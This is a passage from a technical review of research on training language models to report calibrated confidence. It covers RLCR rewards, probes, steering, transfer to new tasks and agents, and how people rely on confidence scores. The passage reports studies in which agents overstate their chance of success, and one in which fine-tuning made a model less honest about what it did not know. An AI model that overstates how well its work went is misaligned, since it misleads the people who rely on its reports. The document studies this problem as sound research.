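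Part of the gain doesn't require new training. Fan and colleagues replaced the finished RLCR model's written number with the average over the digits it might have written. AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.852, but ECE stayed about the same. The average breaks ties between answers but can't correct confidence that is too high overall. Both this average and the two-token method need access to token probabilities, although software could show users the result as a percentage.

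### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

None of these methods includes a KL penalty in the objective or reward it sets out. They protect accuracy by rewarding correct answers or by keeping the confidence reward away from the answer:

| Method | What trains the answer | Compared with | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness reward | −0.9 |
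| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, five models | Nothing | Original model | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT then RLCR | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness reward | +3.0 |
| Fan and colleagues, CREDO | Correctness, with extra weight on surprises | Correctness reward | +4.7 |
| *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* | Correctness plus Brier score | Original model | +1.3 |

In theory, accuracy and calibration don't conflict under RLCR, because the answer most likely to be correct, given with an honest confidence, always has the highest expected reward. They can conflict during training because a single reward covers the whole response. Suppose six of eight responses are right at 0.9 confidence, one is right at 0.1 and one is wrong at 0.9. Their respective rewards are 0.99, 0.19 and −0.81, and the mean over all eight is 0.665. The right answer at 0.1 scores below the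 mean, so training makes its correct solution less likely along with its poor confidence. DCPO and CREDO avoid this by scoring the answer and the confidence separately.

It isn't clear how much RLCR's reward affects accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that models trained with RLCR were less accurate than models trained on correctness alone, by 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.8 points in programming. Wang and colleagues found RLCR 1.2 points more accurate in mathematics. The two studies' mathematics experiments used the same model and source of training problems but different training settings and test sets, so a difference of two points in either direction is weak evidence about the reward's effect.

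*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares reinforcement learning with supervised training. Its reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is equivalent to RLCR's reward. In one evaluation, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. On five sets of factual questions, two kinds of supervised confidence training lowered exact-match accuracy from 24.5% to 21.1% and 22.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 27.4% and had the lowest ECE. Reinforcement learning may have raised accuracy because it rewarded correct answers, whereas the supervised methods trained the model to reproduce confidence labels.

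The paper also trains a model to write an "uncertain" marker while it reasons, so that other software can look up information before the model commits to an answer. These are the rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the model has probability p of being right, its average reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average reward when p is below about 57%. Both averages increase with p, so the model gains nothing by choosing a wrong answer.

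After this training, average accuracy across six sets of questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses that ended with the required answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. If every response without that line was marked wrong, the original model was right in 30% of the responses that had it, and the tuned model in 28.5%. Most of the gain may therefore come from finishing the response in the right format.

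## Does the trained model know its own limits or only which questions are hard?

A low ECE and a high AUROC show that confidence training worked, but not what the model learned from the grades. It may have learned which topics it often gets wrong. It may have learned to check whether an answer fits the question. Or it may have learned to report an internal signal of whether it recalled the answer or guessed.

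Kapoor and colleagues use the example of a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages, to show the difference between judging an answer by its topic and checking the answer itself. Someone who speaks only English can predict Alice's mistakes by recognizing each language from its sound and knowing how often she makes mistakes in it. Learning the languages to check what she says would take more work but give better predictions. Alice's own sense that she is unsure of a word would be a private signal, because no listener has access to it.

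All three accounts can be partly true, but they predict different results:

| What the model learns | If wrong answers replace the training answers | If another model does the judging |
|---|---|---|
| Which topics are hard | Little changes | It does as well after training on the same grades |
| Whether the answer fits the question | Confidence gets much worse | It does better if it knows more about the subject |
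| A private signal | Confidence gets worse if the signal depends on the answer | It does worse, unless it knows enough to make up for this |

A model can score fairly well by basing its confidence only on topic difficulty. If it gets 70% of the questions right in one half of a test and 30% in the other, and reports those rates as its confidence, it can have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.70. That is close to the average AUROC of 0.716 for Kapoor and colleagues' tuned models. But it would report the same confidence whether it answered a given question with "Jupiter" or "Saturn".

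### Training on swapped answers

To test for this, Kapoor and colleagues kept each training question and its correctness label but replaced the model's answer with an incorrect option. If the model had correctly answered "Saturn", the new example might pair "Jupiter" with the label "yes". The answers then no longer help predict the labels, so the model can learn only from the questions.

A model trained this way did about as well as a probe trained on the original answers, but much worse than a model fine-tuned on those answers. Topic difficulty therefore explains part of the learned confidence. The rest has to come from the answers, either because the model checks them or because they contain clues about how the model produced them.

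*Generalized Correctness Models* trains some predictors on the question alone, some on the question and the chosen letter, and some on the question and the whole response. Each addition made predictions of the grades more accurate. With the letter, a predictor can check the answer against its own knowledge. With the whole response, it can also use the wording, since "I believe the answer is 4" may be less reliable than a plain "4". Wording can reveal a model's uncertainty, but anyone who reads the answer can use it.

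Models without confidence training also rely on a question's subject when stating their confidence. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), such models stated higher confidence on questions about famous entities than on questions about obscure ones. Among the obscure ones, fame no longer predicted confidence, and whether the model had known the particular fact predicted it only weakly, with a correlation of 0.134, or about 2% of the variation.

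### Judging another model's answers

For one pair of models, Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B learned to judge Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did, although a private signal should give a model an advantage in judging its own answers. They also trained classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. These classifiers rivaled probes on the models' own activations, even though an embedding contains nothing about what Llama or Mistral knows. Fine-tuning throughout the model still worked much better than either method.

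Kapoor and colleagues contrast these results with the work of Kadavath and colleagues, which they read as saying that models are best at evaluating their own answers and that good confidence is linked to self-knowledge. But Kadavath and colleagues' evidence was mixed, since their models were better at telling right from wrong in smaller models' answers than in their own. The Mistral result isn't decisive either, because Mistral 7B is generally the more capable model and could outperform Llama by checking answers better, even if Llama had a private signal.

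A fairer test takes two models of similar size and has each judge whether its own answers and the other's are correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* does this with Qwen2.5 72B, which gets 83.5% on MMLU, and Llama 3 70B, which gets 78.3%. When they saw the answers, Qwen was the better judge of both models. When they saw only the questions, they were about equally good at predicting either model's success. In one such comparison, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

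A private signal should be easiest to see in the question-only comparison, but accuracy is a poor measure of it. Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would score about as well as either trained model. Equal accuracy could therefore mean that neither model learned much.

The paper has better evidence from a single Qwen3 8B model trained on the graded answers of eight models. This general predictor beat predictors trained on each model alone by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. It also judged Qwen3 8B's answers better than a copy of Qwen3 8B trained only on its own answers (AUROC 0.867 vs. 0.835). The general predictor saw about eight times as many examples, which may explain some of its lead. But other models' grades would help little if the skill consisted mainly of reading a signal private to each model. In a version that saw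 only the question and the chosen letter, removing the name of the answering model lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

This pattern extends beyond correctness. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that the average behavior of other models is a much better predictor of what a model will do than the model's own description of itself.

### Questions on which models disagree

These comparisons could miss a real private signal, because models tend to fail on the same questions. If Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma can answer a question correctly, Llama probably can too, so a probe on Gemma can predict Llama's success.

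Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained probes to predict whether each model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's, taken at the end of the question before any answer. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. The researchers therefore retested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

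On these questions, a model's own activations did better for factual recall but not for mathematics. The factual advantage is about 5% by this measure:

(AUROC from own activations − AUROC from another model's) / (1 − AUROC from another model's)

This is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, so it is smaller than it may sound. In a version of the test that included the larger Qwen3 32B, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034 in AUROC, or 6.8% of the distance. That implies an AUROC of about 0.53 from Gemma's own activations and 0.50 from the best alternative. Gemma's activations held some information that the others lacked, but hardly enough to be useful on these questions.

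The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. During training, signs that the other model would succeed usually meant that the target would too. On questions where the two models disagree, the same signs mislead the probe. This may explain some of the gap, but even then, activations would contain information specific to the model that produced them.

The difference between subjects makes sense because whether a model has stored a fact depends on its training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which any model can read. In the factual tests, the advantage first appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers and then grew, which is consistent with a model retrieving a memory gradually. Ashuach and colleagues also reduced the questions to names and nouns, and found that these still accounted for a large part of the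 probes' success on factual questions. Even with some private information available, much of that success comes from recognizing familiar subjects.

### Being settled on an answer

If a trained model does use a signal of its own, the signal may be how settled it is on an answer, which is different from whether the answer is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, measured both. They fine-tuned ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give the correct option. They then compared the predictions with the model's consistency:

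consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives probability 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy on the question is 0.01.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation on new topics averaged 0.73. But the learned confidence didn't always follow accuracy most closely. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5 9B:

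| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered different topics. On the medical questions, the model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy on many of them was much lower. It was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

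Consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy, because a capable model that consistently gives the same answer is usually right. Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training and could do so on unfamiliar questions. The models learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training data. One explanation is that training first connects an existing signal of consistency to the model's reported confidence, then teaches the model where that signal is misleading. The models answered with a single letter and without reasoning, so confidence in a written answer may work differently.

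Probes have a related problem, because a model usually judges its own answers correctly. A probe trained on grades could therefore pick up either whether an answer is right or whether the model thinks it is. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two by looking at right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed, with at least 70% confidence in each case.

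Lu subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones to get a direction that should point toward correctness. When the direction came from mathematics and the test was on film trivia, or the reverse, it ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected in all eight comparisons, across four models. Although Lu had fitted the direction only to the grades, on the new subject it mostly tracked the model's opinion of its answers. Lu selected these cases because the model's opinion and the grade disagreed, so they don't show how often models misjudge their answers. But they are the cases where a user most needs the confidence to differ from what the model believes.

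The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked models a trivia question and, in a separate prompt, whether they knew the answer. They then trained the models with a reward for being right and for predicting correctly whether they would be. Their main measure is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

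The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model says "yes, I know", and the false alarm rate is the corresponding share of incorrectly answered questions. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate to a position on a normal curve, and d′ is the hit rate's position minus the false alarm rate's. A d′ of 0 means that the model says "yes" equally often whether its answers are right or wrong. Qwen2.5 3B's d′ rose from 0.29 before training to 1.02 afterwards. Its published figures imply that it said "yes" on 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before training, and on 71% and 31% afterwards.

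This measure corrects for a general tendency to say "yes". Gemini 3 Flash said it knew the answer 96% of the time, and its replies matched the outcome on 90.7% of questions. Saying "yes" every time would have matched on 92.7%, the share of questions it answered correctly.

Park and colleagues also taught a model some fictional facts before training it to judge its own knowledge of real trivia. It became better at judging its knowledge of the fictional facts too, though it was never trained to judge whether it knew them. Error rates learned from trivia topics can't easily explain this improvement, but a signal of how settled the model is on its answer could. The result is therefore compatible with what Yax and colleagues found.

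### Why stated confidence can miss what the activations contain

Information in a model's activations doesn't have to reach the number it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. They then compared the directions the two probes used:

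cosine similarity = a · b / ( |a| · |b| )

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions usually have a cosine close to zero, so these two were about as different as two random ones.

Probes with perpendicular directions can still give correlated predictions, so Miao and Ungar also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its predictive power. This is better evidence that the models' stated confidence depended little on the information about accuracy. Miao and Ungar call the problem a "readout failure", meaning that the model contains this information but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

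They could also change the stated confidence directly by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations as it runs. The direction was the difference between activations that led to high and low stated confidence. Adding or subtracting it moved Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to as high as 86% or as low as 18%. They then used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each question and steered the model toward it. This reduced Llama's ECE from 14.9% to 3.7% and Mistral 7B's from 35.1% to 3.3%.

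The steering shows that stated confidence is easy to change, but the improvement comes from the probe, which was trained on graded answers. A developer could show users the probe's number instead. The probe is also applied to the question before the model answers, so much of what it detects may be question difficulty, which another model or a sentence embedding could also detect. "Readout failure" is a good description of what these models do with information about accuracy, but that information may not be knowledge of their own limits.

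Steering can also show whether an internal signal affects what a model does. Kumaran and colleagues built a direction for Gemma 3 27B from questions where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining and questions where it barely did. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when strongly steered toward low confidence and on 7.0% when strongly steered toward high confidence. Because the questions were chosen by how much the model preferred to answer, the direction may include a general readiness to answer as well as confidence. Their analysis attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in the model's confidence in its options and 26% to a change in how confident it had to be before it answered.

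The signal was much less closely related to whether Gemma's answers were correct. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that Gemma got about 51% of the additional questions right, not much worse than when it was most cautious. A probe on its activations before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of just 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that internal confidence drives the decision to abstain, but that the model has no privileged access to whether its answer is correct.

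### Does training add knowledge or connect it?

Most of the improvement probably comes from the model learning to use information it already has when it reports its confidence. About 1,000 graded answers are enough for most of the benefit. That is too few to teach a model much about its strengths and weaknesses across dozens of subjects, but it can teach the model to check an answer against what it knows about the subject, and to lower its confidence when several answers seem about equally likely.

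The grades add information that pretraining doesn't provide about how often the model is right when it is in a particular state. They can also reveal particular weaknesses, such as a type of calculation the model usually gets wrong. Results from Yax and colleagues suggest that what the model learns about these weaknesses doesn't generalize far beyond the training questions.

The difference matters for misconceptions. If a model has learned a false fact, it gives the same answer every time and endorses it when asked, so neither having the model check its answer nor measuring its consistency exposes the mistake. Grades on similar questions might expose it, and so might a judge that has learned the correct fact. This is a good reason to use a different and more capable model as the judge where one is available.

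A trained model can therefore often identify questions that are hard for it and answers it is unsure of, but it is much worse at identifying false answers it is confident in.

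## Does the learned confidence hold on new tasks, and does it help people?

Developers train a model's confidence on questions with known answers, but users can ask about anything. A model that has mostly learned which familiar questions are hard may report misleading confidence on unfamiliar ones. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor and colleagues tested their tuned models on new subjects, new question formats and programming. Later researchers tested harder cases, such as tasks with many steps and models that change after their confidence training.

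### New subjects, formats and unanswerable questions

The training questions included almost no social science, while MMLU has many questions on subjects such as economics and sociology. The tuned models' confidence was still about as good on social science as on other subjects. The models can't have memorized error rates for topics they had hardly seen. However, exam questions look similar across subjects, so this is a mild test.

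Confidence trained on open questions transferred well to multiple choice, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. One likely reason is that open answers can be wrong in ways that a list of options rules out, such as being vague or incomplete. Even so, the tuned models often did better across formats than the original models did with an uncertainty query.

Kapoor and colleagues also used SelfAware, a mix of answerable questions and questions with no known answer. The tuned models were calibrated on the answerable questions and gave the unanswerable ones lower confidence than untrained methods did. That is a modest standard, since any definite answer to an unanswerable question should get a confidence near zero.

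### Programming

The programming test was a bigger change, because the training data contained no code. The models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy problems from the website LeetCode, and a solution counted as right only if it passed every test case. The table compares the original models' replies to the uncertainty query with the tuned models' replies:

| Model | Solutions that passed | ECE, original | ECE, tuned | AUROC, original | AUROC, tuned |
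|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 70.2% |

AUROC rose by 19 to 23 points for all three models, but ECE improved only for Mistral 7B. The samples are small. Llama solved only two problems, so its AUROC depends on how those two correct programs ranked against the other 60.

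Llama's figures imply that the tuned model's average confidence was between 43% and 50%, although only 3% of its programs worked. That confidence would have been about right for its multiple-choice MMLU answers, about half of which were correct. Mistral 7B had more room to improve. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence before training was about 98%.

### Why ranking can transfer when calibration doesn't

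The right confidence for an answer depends on how much it looks like a right answer and on how common right answers are. In terms of odds,

p / (1 − p) = L · π / (1 − π)

Here π is the base rate, the share of answers that are right on this kind of task. L is how many times more often right answers look like this one than wrong answers do. Suppose a model learns its confidence where half its answers are right, then moves to a task where L is unchanged but the base rate is lower:

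| Learned confidence | Right confidence if 27.4% of answers are right | Right confidence if 3.2% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The answers stay in the same order in every column, so AUROC doesn't change. But a model that keeps reporting the confidence in the left column is badly overconfident on the new task.

The correction subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every answer. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it never moves a confidence across 0.5. Kapoor and colleagues also chose the temperature on questions like the training ones, which don't show how often the models' programs fail. A developer could estimate the new base rate by grading some answers from the new task. With 50 graded answers and a true rate of 27.4%, the estimate would typically be off by about six percentage points.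 The correction fixes the overall level of confidence, but it can't help if the signs of a right answer differ on the new task.

### Reasoning models and long answers

Both problems appear in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics and also tested it on eight other question sets, including trivia and reading comprehension. RLCR is the reinforcement learning method that rewards correctness and calibration together, and CalibSFT is the supervised stage that can precede it.

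| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, other | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 45.4% | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 44.0% | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 45.7% | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

Training on mathematics also improved confidence on questions outside mathematics, but ECE there was still about twice as high as on mathematics. For the model trained with RLCR alone, accuracy was 21 points lower outside mathematics and ECE was 17 points higher, as we would expect if its confidence stayed near the level that suited mathematics. AUROC also fell, so the lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

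Wang and colleagues also checked whether average confidence was higher on question sets where accuracy was higher. Outside mathematics, the correlation was 0.51 after RLCR alone and 0.73 when CalibSFT came first. These figures are rough because they come from only eight sets, but they suggest that a model can learn to lower its confidence somewhat on harder tasks.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On unfamiliar science and trivia questions, this training gave both a 7B and a 30B model a lower ECE than the best method that uses a single confidence. The paper still describes calibration on unfamiliar tasks as challenging.

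Long answers need more than one confidence score. If a biography contains 20 independent claims that each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. A single score of 36% would be correct, but the reader wouldn't know which claims to check. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to every sentence. The reward doesn't penalize a false statement if the model gives it low confidence. Scoring sentences avoids having to split the text into single claims, and readers find the result easier to interpret. However, a sentence that is half true and half false still gets only one score.

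### Tasks with many steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by editing files and running programs. The useful confidence for an agent is the probability that the whole task will succeed. Agents without confidence training badly overestimate this probability. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compares the success rates agents predicted after finishing 100 difficult programming tasks with their actual success rates. A GPT agent predicted 73% and achieved 35%, a Gemini agent predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and a Claude agent predicted 61% and achieved 27%.

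Agents don't necessarily judge their chances of success more accurately as they work, either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models gave a new estimate of those chances after every action on a programming task. All the Claude Sonnet models tested became more overconfident on average as they progressed, because their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail.

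In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to predict its success in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At each step the agent writes an action and a confidence, and a Brier-score reward compares that confidence with whether the whole attempt succeeds. Training included a small KL penalty. The agent's success rate stayed at 19–20%, while ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across the four versions of the reward.

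Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always reported 0.057 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, so the worst score was no better than that of the constant agent.

The trained agents got better at ranking, with AUROC in the first three steps of an attempt rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in task difficulty. This same-task AUROC did not clearly improve. It was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. The agents had learned to recognize earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts were going badly. In a second text game, TextWorld,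 training did raise the same-task AUROC, but only near the start.

This is enough to help a developer decide at the outset which tasks to give to a person. In ALFWorld, the success rate among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The confidence is much less useful for deciding when to stop an attempt that is under way.

Another option is to train a separate model, called a calibrator, to predict the agent's success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this using features of the whole attempt, such as how token-level uncertainty changes from step to step, and reports that the calibrator transfers to other tasks and domains without retraining.

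### Other languages

The evidence about languages is less direct. Huang and colleagues studied the probabilities of answer options rather than trained confidence, but they found that calibration can get worse in a language missing from the training data. After instruction tuning without any Yoruba text, a model's confidence on Yoruba questions rose while its accuracy stayed the same. Label smoothing reduced this overconfidence, again without Yoruba examples.

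A confidence adapter trained in English could have a similar problem in languages with little training text. Models are usually less accurate in those languages, so a confidence level that suits English answers would be too high.

### When the model changes after confidence training

Each time developers update a model, its learned confidence can become out of date. Updates can affect even confidence measures that need no training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests 12 such measures, based on token probabilities or agreement among samples, with six models and three tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning, the measures became worse at sorting good outputs from bad ones in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. The direction of the change was not predictable from the model before fine-tuning.

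Fine-tuning can also make verbalized confidence worse. In one setting in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score of verbalized confidence on TruthfulQA by 14.7 points. Adjusting the learning rate according to the loss limited the increase to 9.1 points.

In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained confidence stays accurate as a model's knowledge changes. They trained confidence adapters on early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining, and tested them on later ones.

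Many questions are easy or hard for every checkpoint, so an adapter can do well just by recognizing difficulty. The researchers therefore also tested on contrast sets, made up of questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. Confidence that depends only on the question is no better than chance on these sets. Adapters from earlier checkpoints fell short of adapters trained on the later checkpoints themselves, and so did agreement among the model's likely answers. These are the AUROC figures for Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy*:

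| Source of confidence | All questions | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among likely answers | 0.886 | 0.760 |
| Adapter trained on the later checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.825 |

The contrast-set figures are inflated because later checkpoints usually know more. On a different set of trivia questions, simply trusting the later Marin checkpoint gave an AUROC of 0.783. Training one adapter on several checkpoints improved results on the contrast sets, probably because it favors signals that work for more than one checkpoint.

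*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) is more optimistic about probes. A probe trained on an early checkpoint predicted the final checkpoint's success with an AUROC of about 0.75, and the paper concludes that the link between activations and correctness doesn't depend on the exact weights. But that AUROC covers all questions, so the probe could have reached it largely by recognizing the ones that stay hard as training continues. The paper also finds that LoRA adapters become obsolete, because they learn corrections to weights that later training changes.

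Repairing a model's confidence may not take much training. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), fine-tuning on HotpotQA made a model less honest about what it didn't know, but probes could still detect what it didn't know from its activations. Another 60 training steps restored much of its honesty.

Software that uses confidence cutoffs also needs checking. *Continual Calibration* (2026) finds that cutoffs can stop working after fine-tuning even when accuracy holds. It recommends keeping a small set of graded examples for each task and resetting the cutoffs after every update. This also corrects for changes in the base rate.

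### Do people act on the confidence?

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether calibrated confidence changes what people do. They recruited 181 people in the United States, about 20 per condition, and had each person answer 60 multiple-choice MMLU questions. In most conditions, participants could see an answer from Mistral 7B Instruct and a confidence score. The score came from a tuned model, a prompted model without tuning, or a random number generator.

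The researchers had first tried GPT-3.5 answers from a set chosen so that the model did well in most subjects. People sensibly accepted nearly all of them, which left little room for confidence to affect their decisions, so the researchers switched to the weaker Mistral model.

People agreed with Mistral more often when a tuned model's confidence was high and less often when it was low. They largely ignored the random scores. The untrained scores clustered in a narrow range, so they gave people little information. Average accuracy was about the same whichever scores people saw, and the people who did worst on the test benefited most.

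With 20 people per condition, a gain of a few percentage points in average accuracy would be hard to detect. The result for the weakest participants depends on even fewer people.

In their comments, several participants described using a confidence cutoff. One became skeptical below 50%, another usually accepted answers above 45%, and a third was comfortable above 40%. One person with no idea of the answer followed the model whatever its confidence. That can be a good strategy, because it is best to follow the model whenever it is more likely to be right than the person is.

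This rule also helps explain why confidence scores may do little for average accuracy. Suppose the model reports 70% confidence on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and is perfectly calibrated. If a person is equally likely to be right on both halves, the results are:

| Person's own accuracy | Never follows the model | Always follows it | Follows it when its confidence is higher than their own accuracy |
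|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 80% |

The scores help most when the person and the model are about equally good. Someone who is always worse than the model benefits only if the scores lead them to follow it more often, which may be what happened to the weakest participants. To decide when to follow the model, a person has to compare its confidence with their own chance of being right, so the scores must be calibrated as well as rank answers correctly.

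Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary and give three reasons for caution:

- Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could judge the model's reliability without the scores. Confidence might matter more in ordinary use, where people often don't find out.
- MMLU is hard for non-experts, and the largest difference was between having the model's help and having none. People who trust their own knowledge more might behave differently.
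- Many people find numerical probabilities hard to use, so another way of showing confidence might work better.

### Other studies of reliance

Other experiments suggest that calibrated confidence doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which showing a model's confidence helped people trust it appropriately but was not enough to improve joint decisions. In a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people made better final decisions when the model appeared more confident than it should have been. Exaggerated confidence can help when people are too reluctant to take good advice, but it does harm when the advice is bad.

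The 2025 paper's own approach adjusts calibrated confidence using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, for example by giving small ones too much weight. This improved people's decisions, but the displayed number is no longer the model's actual chance of being right, which could mislead anyone who takes it literally.

Confident wording also carries a risk that varies by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested 45 bilingual people per language on difficult trivia questions. It calculated risk by multiplying how often people relied on confident-sounding answers by how often such answers were wrong. The risk was highest in Japanese, at nearly 1.6 times that in English. Calibration that works in one language may therefore not protect people equally well in another.

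*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment comparing ways of showing uncertainty. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the model more often but didn't make them better at spotting its errors. A score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer did too, and it also led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Some people may have relied on the uncertainty display instead of checking the answer, which is a risk even when the confidence is well calibrated.
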